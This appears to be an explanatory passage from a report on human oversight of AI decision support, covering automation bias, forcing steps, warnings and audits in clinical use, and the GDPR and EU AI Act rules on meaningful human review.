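If people need subject knowledge to judge an AI's advice, it matters whether they keep that knowledge once the AI does most of the work. Mitchell and colleagues based their worry about lost practice on *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial plant operators. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to monitor the system and handle the rest, including rare emergencies for which they are out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, although the designers may have hoped they would need less.

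Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand. The plant could rely on their skills for years, but their successors would have no chance to learn them. A hospital may be in a similar position if the senior radiologists who catch its AI tool's mistakes trained without AI. Their performance would then be weak evidence of how well the next generation will do.

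*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

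| | Colonoscopies without AI | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the tool arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The fall remained after adjustment for other factors.

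Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, however, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review mentions trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The patient mix seems especially important, because once a centre has the tool, staff may use it for the patients they are most worried about. Patients examined without AI would then have fewer adenomas, and their detection rate would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as ever.

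If the doctors did get worse, they may have got used to a tool that draws their eyes to suspicious areas, and searched less actively when it was off. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias as largely a problem of attention. The doctors may not have lost any knowledge, since it would be surprising for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. A lapse in attention would also be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but a missed growth is just as bad for the patient in either case.

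The study measured how doctors performed without the tool, but a decision-maker usually has it in front of her. The results apply most directly when the tool fails to mark a growth, because the doctor then has to find it herself, much as she would without AI. They apply less directly when the tool marks something harmless, because she already knows where to look and only has to judge what she sees. A doctor could get worse at searching but stay just as good at rejecting false alarms.

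AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later, independent colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so it is even weaker evidence than the Polish study. But both results could be right. When the tool marks a growth that a trainee overlooked, she can inspect it at once and learn what she missed. An experienced doctor has less to learn from the marks and may lose an established habit of searching.

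## Procedures that make people judge for themselves

If an experienced doctor searches less actively once a tool marks growths for her, a hospital could hide the marks until she has finished her own search. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts automatic acceptance and makes the person think about the case. *Show me the evidence* divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves, such as forcing steps, and those that help people understand the AI and its reliability. Organisations can also change which cases they send to a reviewer and how they check the reviewer's work.

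### Answering first, asking or waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea of forcing steps from medicine, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

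Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately. Others first had to complete one of three forcing steps: give their own answer, click a button to ask for the recommendation, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Recommendation shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
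| Right answer, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to about 67%, so the forcing steps also made people reject more good advice. On these rough estimates, discrimination ($d'$) rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5, a small improvement.

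The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that having people answer before they see the AI's answer works better than a delay. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with sick aliens, answering first did reduce overreliance, mainly under time pressure. The dermatology experiments offer weak evidence of the same effect.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people who had been wrong corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, although the AI may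 have made its mistakes on questions where people were already unsure.

Chen and colleagues also tried showing people AI-generated questions that prompted them to reflect, and asking them to enter their own confidence. Neither significantly improved accuracy. Only 18 people tried each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Forcing steps take time, and users tend to dislike them. A 30-second wait on each of 200 recommendations would take 100 minutes of a reviewer's day. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the system as more complex with forcing steps (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Across all the designs, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking its users would therefore probably reject the most effective ones.

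Forcing steps may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants into high and low groups by "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that the steps mostly helped the high group. But when the AI was wrong, the share of right ingredients rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The gap was clearer for answers that also had the best substitute, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the high group's increase was statistically significant. They tested each group separately, which can't establish that the difference between the groups was more than chance.

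Some other evidence also suggests that the benefit is uneven. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. If this is typical, adding a forcing step in a hospital may help the staff who most need it less than it helps their colleagues.

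### Holding back part of the advice

A less disruptive option is to show the recommendation immediately but give only part of the explanation, so the person has to complete the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two tests of this. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with either no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

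Partial explanations were meant to make people accept fewer wrong suggestions. They did so compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. This makes sense if readers can easily check a full explanation, as they often can with a spelling correction, because removing half of it makes checking harder and leaves them less to check. Partial explanations might do better where a full one persuades people without giving them anything to check, as a fluent paragraph about a skin mole can, but neither experiment tested that.

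A language model can also give the reasoning but leave out the answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this with two other changes to a chatbot's advice. Its 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half the time.

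One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, or a calculation for the jar with the final step missing.

The table shows how often people switched to GPT-4o's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own. The last column gives $d'$, calculated from the two percentages.

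| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| With answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced overreliance. Underreliance appeared to rise, from 34% to 48% with highlighting and to 42% with withholding, but neither rise was statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice.

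There is only weak evidence that one sentence at the bottom of the screen works this well. The result comes from two questions, was only just significant ($p = 0.04$) and was one of many comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the same ratio for the jars. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no significant difference. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

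Withholding the answer had clearer drawbacks. In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation moved at least slightly towards helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people who saw the result. They also moved towards unhelpful advice less often (57% instead of 85%). Relative to the time spent on their first estimate, they took nearly twice as long over the advice as people who saw the result. Some may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing for a small bonus. So withholding the result reduced reliance partly by making the advice more tedious to use.

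The highlighting shows how a technically sensible signal can confuse people. Red marked words to which GPT-4o had assigned a probability below about 37% as it wrote, and pink marked those below about 61%. But a word can have a low probability just because several others would have fitted equally well. "Large", "big" and "sizeable" might share the probability between them even when the model's uncertainty about the fact is low. The participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the words, and rated the highlighted advice as less accurate, helpful and reassuring than ordinary advice.

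On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a doubtful guide to which of her decisions need a second look. Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, so all these effects occurred with a forcing step already in place.

### A traffic light on each recommendation

A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help a doctor decide which one to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that changes from case to case. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians with training in AI, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could consult or ignore. As in their earlier trial, they planted clinically significant errors in three of the six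 recommendations.

One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

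Both groups saw the same errors, so the difference can't come from one group having better advice, as it could in the earlier trial. If the warnings had no effect on scores for the three sound recommendations, they must have raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. The score measures the physician's reasoning as a whole, not the number of errors rejected. It could also mask some harm, such as physicians doubting sound advice because of an orange light.

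The traffic light gave the physicians new information as well as a reason to take care. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was green only if all three ratings were 100%. It was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, and otherwise orange. If that accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% would average 88% and turn the light red.

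A physician could therefore have improved her score by distrusting the recommendations with red lights, without reading any of them more carefully. The accuracy figure at the top of the screen was the same for every case, so it could only make her more cautious in general. The trial tested the lights and the figure together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Adding a group that saw only the accuracy figure would help to separate their effects.

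The light may also work less well in a clinic. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that had written the recommendations. In the trial, people had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made and had a fair chance of detecting them. It may well miss mistakes of its own. The other two models may miss some of the same ones, since language models learn from much of the same text.

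When the traffic light is wrong, it can do harm by making a doctor relax. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a doctor without the light catches 40% of them. With the light, she studies the red cases and catches 60% of their errors, but she only glances at the green ones and catches 10%.

| Errors with a red light | Errors with a green light | Caught on red | Caught on green | Total caught |
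|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| 60 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The light helps her only if it flags more than 60 of the 100 errors. Yet relaxing at green could be sensible from her point of view. In the first row, if the light also turns red on 180 of the 900 correct recommendations, only 4% of the green ones are wrong, compared with 10% of all recommendations. The hospital would have to measure how often the light is green on ChatGPT's own errors, and the planted errors can't show this.

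### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems should stop telling people what to decide and instead supply evidence for and against hypotheses that people suggest. A doctor could suggest melanoma, look at the evidence on both sides, do the same for other diagnoses, and then make up her own mind. She couldn't defer to the system's recommendation, because it wouldn't give one. Miller calls this hypothesis-driven decision support, or evaluative AI.

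One way to produce the evidence uses a quantity called the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a finding is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is otherwise:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{alternatives})}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose again that 80% of melanomas and 40% of harmless moles are asymmetrical. Asymmetry then has a weight of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If 20% of melanomas but 60% of harmless moles have an even colour, an even colour has a weight of $\log \frac{1}{3}$, or −1.10. If the two findings are independent within each group, the weights add up to −0.41. Someone who started with a 50% chance of melanoma should now put it at 40%.

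The weights account for how common each feature is in harmless moles, which the one-sided written explanations in the dermatology experiments did not. However, a lay reader still has to trust the system's estimates.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this approach that gave people evidence for and against hypotheses. These people made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation, though their underreliance was slightly higher. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. Participants used the evidence differently from the other displays, which suggests that they weren't just working out the hidden recommendation and following it.

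*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes software that applies the approach to photographs of skin cancer and displays evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. The paper shows that developers can build such a system for medical images, but not that doctors would diagnose better with it.

Hypothesis-driven support is meant to keep people from adopting the AI's answer without forming their own, but it depends on the person thinking of the right hypothesis. A doctor who never considers a rare infection won't ask for evidence about it, whereas an ordinary recommendation might have named it. The system could list every plausible diagnosis with its evidence, but she would then have much more to read, and might just pick the one with the most evidence in its favor.

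Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale. A bank with 10,000 applications a day can't ask an officer to propose and test hypotheses about each one. So his approach best suits difficult decisions that an expert makes one at a time.

### Correcting a likely misconception

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer over another one, while an ordinary explanation only gives reasons for the answer. If the system can predict a person's likely mistake, it can explain why its answer differs from theirs. For example, it might tell a lay person who thinks a lopsided mole must be dangerous, "You may be worried about the shape, but 40% of harmless moles are lopsided, and the even colour suggests this one is harmless."

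Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) state their main finding in their title, *Contrastive explanations that anticipate human misconceptions can improve human decision-making skills*. Such explanations address a lack of knowledge and could also counter the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. A person who learns how common asymmetry is can use that fact to judge the next mole, even without the AI. In the pooled studies of people working with AI, explanations looked most useful where people also learned the right answers, so giving people those answers might help them learn from contrastive explanations too.

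Better skill should eventually help people catch the AI's errors. If a doctor is right 75% of the time, a tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the tool is three times as likely as the doctor to be right when they disagree. If her accuracy rises to 90%, the two are equally likely to be right, so she needs much less additional evidence to override the tool.

A contrastive explanation is risky because it gives the person an argument against the answer she was about to choose. This corrects her mistake when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong and she was right, it gives her an argument against the correct answer, aimed at her own reasons for believing it. A test of people's skill after the AI has gone wouldn't detect this, so researchers would also have to measure how often contrastive explanations lead people to abandon right answers.

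### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The remedies described so far change what a person sees in each case. An organisation can also give her fewer cases by accepting the recommendations that the AI is confident about and sending her the rest.

Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer has 2,000 minutes. If she reviews every case, she has two minutes for each and perhaps catches 40% of the errors, or 20. Now suppose she reviews only the 200 cases that the tool's confidence score marks as doubtful, and these contain 35 of the errors. She has ten minutes for each, and if she catches 80% of the errors among them, she catches 28.

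Routing should also reduce the prevalence effect, since the tool is now wrong in 17.5% of the cases she sees instead of 5%. But she won't see the other 15 errors, which are the ones the tool was most confident about. A tool with a systematic fault, such as a failure to recognise images from a new scanner, may make hundreds of errors with high confidence.

Reviewers seem to prefer this kind of work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology checked an AI's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly, or about making sure that borderline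 students got a fair grade. The workshops didn't measure which approach caught more errors.

The closest field evidence is a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden (Lång and colleagues, 2023), where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the mammograms that an AI system rated as highest-risk, and one radiologist read the rest. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers. The trial is good evidence that AI can help a clinic direct its radiologists' attention. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't establish that a hospital can safely leave mammograms unread when the AI is confident about them.

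### Planting errors and auditing approvals

A hospital can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the image was planted. For AI recommendations, the evidence comes mostly from experiments, such as Anthropic's test in which 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The idea of using planted errors as a routine check on people who review AI is largely borrowed from airports.

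If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%, plus or minus 15 percentage points. The hospital should also count how many correct recommendations she rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 40. Planting errors also makes them less rare. If 4,000 cases contain 20 real errors, another 40 would triple the number she encounters, which may keep her looking. The hospital can also pay her for catching them, as Yin and colleagues propose.

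The 40 planted cases would take her 80 minutes, at two minutes each. The hospital also has to correct each planted error the moment she approves it, so that it never affects a patient. And the planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. If they are easier to spot, the hospital will overestimate how well its reviewers do. If they look artificial in some other way, reviewers may learn to spot planted errors and still miss real ones.

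In an audit, another doctor rejudges a random sample of approved recommendations, preferably without seeing the AI's answer. This doesn't require fake cases. Accountants and manufacturers have long checked samples this way. The sample has to be fairly large if errors are rare. An auditor who finds 4 errors in 200 approvals can conclude only that the true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%. If she finds none, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

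The hospital can't use accuracy or the number of missed errors to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything a good tool recommends. It could ask reviewers to record their reasons, but a tired reviewer can copy the AI's reasons.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a more demanding record for work that people delegate to AI agents, in which each important choice comes with the condition that would have reversed it. A second reader should then be able to predict from the record how the choice would change if the facts did. The same test could apply to a doctor's approval. The note "no bleeding, agree with AI" fails because it gives no such condition. The note "discharged because the area around the injury is sharp and clear; would have repeated the scan if it were blurred" passes, and an auditor can compare it with the scan and with what the doctor did when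 other scans were blurred.

Lumbroso recognises that a reviewer, or a language model writing for her, could invent a plausible condition, but points out that others could still check it and find it wrong, which they couldn't do if she gave no condition. The proposal rests on examples from Lumbroso's own work, which the paper describes as illustrations rather than controlled evidence. It would also take time on every case, so a hospital might reserve it for overrides and high-risk approvals.

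A review of individual records can still miss a pattern. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion along racial lines when defendants had identical risk scores. The pattern was visible only in statistics from many cases. An audit therefore needs to compare decisions across groups of people as well as examine single files.

### The remedies compared

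| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, asking or waiting | Accepting advice without thinking about the case | Experiments, mostly with lay people; less overreliance in some, no benefit in others | Time, dislike and some rejected good advice |
| Partial explanation | Skimming the explanation | Two online experiments; better than none, worse than a full one | A harder check |
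| Disclaimer | Forgetting that the AI can be wrong | One online experiment; helped on logic questions only | Little time, but people may learn to ignore it |
| Highlighted uncertain words | Missing the weak parts of an answer | Same experiment; less overreliance | Confusion and perhaps more underreliance |
| Withheld answer | Copying the answer | Same experiment; less overreliance | Much more time, and ignored good advice |
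| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Not knowing which advice to doubt | One randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors | False reassurance when the light is wrong |
| Evidence for and against hypotheses | Adopting the AI's view before forming one's own | Experiments; better accuracy | More reading, slightly more underreliance, unsuited to high volumes |
| Contrastive explanation | Lack of knowledge | Experimental evidence of better skills | May argue people out of right answers |
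| Sending people only doubtful cases | Too many cases and too few errors | Field trial of a related method in breast screening | Nobody sees the AI's confident errors |
| Planted errors | Not knowing whether reviewers catch mistakes | Experiments; routine use borrowed from airport security | Extra cases, and safeguards to keep planted errors from doing harm |
| Audit of approvals | Errors that reviewers let through | Borrowed from accounting and manufacturing | A second expert's time and large samples |

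## What the law requires and what happens in offices

Whether an organisation adopts any of these procedures depends partly on the law. A law can require someone to supply information, which is formal transparency, or require that a person be able to use it, which is closer to functional intelligibility. It can also protect both the official or doctor who makes the decision and the applicant or patient it affects.

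### Human involvement that doesn't count

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

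The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to involve a person, however little she does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that most AI systems probably fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because a human takes part, so outsiders may learn little about them. They use "humanwashing" to mean describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safe, without evidence that the human makes a difference.

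Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. To take the decision outside Article 22, her oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

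The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into statute. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, subject to safeguards, so the test often determines which safeguards a person gets rather than whether the organisation may automate.

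Under these rules, a clerk with no power to refuse doesn't count as a reviewer. The rules are harder to apply to the doctor with two minutes to review a decision, who has the authority and competence to change it but may approve whatever she sees. An inspector can't tell whether she does this by counting her overrides, because careful reviewers also rarely override a very good tool.

### When the score is the decision

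In a case that reached the EU Court of Justice (C-634/21), Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that it only calculates a score and that the bank makes the decision. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked how SCHUFA scored her. It gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could have denied making a decision. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024), sees the ruling as a way to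 stop people getting round Article 22.

The court's test concerns how much influence the score has, not whether the bank's employee makes an informed decision. An employee who nearly always follows the score may have good reasons. But for the applicant, the score largely determines the result whether or not the employee has good reasons, so it makes sense for her rights to cover it.

### An explanation for the person affected

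The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions. Nannini describes a long dispute over whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice largely settled the dispute in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so the credit agency could not satisfy the law by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. If the agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had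 to give that information to the regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For example, the agency might say that she would have passed if it had not recorded an unpaid bill from 2021. If she never had such a bill, she would then know what to contest.

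This kind of explanation lets the applicant check a fact about herself, but it would help an official less, because he has to judge a prediction. He can learn from it that the bill mattered to the score, but not whether people with one unpaid bill from years ago usually pay for their phones.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with special rules for systems it classes as high-risk, adds another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment, welfare and migration. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

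Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 applies even if a human made the decision, as long as the decision was based on the system's output. An office might therefore have to explain what its official did with the recommendation. If he had 40 seconds and clicked "accept", the applicant would learn from an honest explanation how little review she got.

BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. BEUC is asking for functional intelligibility for the consumer rather than for the official who makes the decision. A refused applicant may get an excellent explanation a month later even though the official who refused her never understood the AI's recommendation.

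### What the AI Act requires for the decision-maker

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions they can understand. But the deployer is usually an organisation, such as a hospital, whose IT department may understand instructions that the doctor on duty has never seen.

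Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias
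- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The law requires much more than disclosure. It covers knowledge and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But on automation bias, it requires only that people be able to remain aware of it, and reminders to verify did little to help the participants in Skitka's flight simulator.

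For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border control where it would be disproportionate. Two people who both saw the system's answer before checking it could make the same mistake.

Deployers also have duties. Article 26, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include time, but the law sets no minimum, and the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A provider can supply a useful explanation and still have no control over whether a hospital doubles the number of scans it gives its doctors.

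*Article 26* also requires deployers to tell people if an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. This lets a person know there may be something to ask about, but it doesn't help her judge the decision.

None of these articles explicitly requires the overseer to reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as requiring evidence. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If regulators adopted that definition, a provider would have to show both what its display contains and what people do with it.

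### When the rules apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The EU published the amendment as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July 2026.

| Rule | Whose understanding it protects | What it requires | Applies from |
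|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, information about logic | Affected person | An intelligible explanation of how the system reached the result | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Neither directly | Limits on solely automated decisions, and usually a right to human intervention | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Output that the deployer can interpret, and clear instructions | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
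| AI Act, Article 14 | Decision-maker or other overseer | A system that enables people to understand, question and override it | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseer; affected person | Competent overseers with authority and support; notice to affected people | Same dates; notice covers Annex III only |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision | Probably 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |

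A loan officer's scoring tool would normally fall under the 2027 date. The doctor's scan reader would probably fall under the 2028 date, because EU law already regulates medical devices as products. Her patient may have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

It is uncertain when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus does not list it among the postponed provisions, so the general date of 2 August 2026 should apply. But the right to an explanation under Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is postponed until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules and does not mention Article 86 separately. An applicant who asks for an explanation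 today might therefore do better to rely on the GDPR, if it covers her case.

The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system lawfully put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their providers must comply even without such a change, but they have until 2 August 2030. A welfare office could therefore use an unchanged system for almost four more years before these duties apply to it.

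The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, so an employer who offers a course may comply even if staff learn little from it.

### Polish job centres

Officials in three public services had the power to depart from a computer's recommendation, but they seem to have used it very differently.

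Poland introduced a system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program awarded points for distance from the labour market and readiness to work. The clerk could change the result. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people in the third profile could get much less than others.

Clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100, according to figures that the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation obtained and published in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). A later article by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, attributed this to the clerks' lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the process was objective.

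Such a low rate could mean that the profiles were nearly always right. But if even one profile in ten was wrong, clerks corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if every change they made was an improvement. It's hard to say which profiles were right, because a profile was partly a judgement about what help a person deserved. The count may also understate the clerks' influence, because how they phrase the questions and type in the answers can affect the profile that the program calculates.

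The clerks also had little information beyond what the program had. They had met the person, but the program calculated the points from answers the clerks had just typed in. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a government regulation, rather than a statute, specified which data the system could use. This defect was unrelated to whether clerks could judge the profiles. The government abandoned profiling the following year.

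### The Home Office's "accept" button

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends what officials should do next in the cases of people who may face removal from the country. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law and published its findings in 2024. According to *The Guardian*'s report on the training manual, officials have to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but to accept one they only have to click a button and confirm that they have updated the case on other systems.

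Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about 10. If each rejection requires a form that takes six minutes to fill in, rejecting all 10 would take an hour, so he may reject only the two or three he doubts most. The form raises the level of doubt he needs before he rejects a recommendation, but it doesn't change how well he can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The Home Office has said that the tool only helps to prioritise work and that an official reviews every recommendation. There seem to be no public figures for how often officials reject recommendations, so nobody outside the Home Office can tell how much the extra work the form requires affects their decisions. Officials might reject recommendations freely despite the form.

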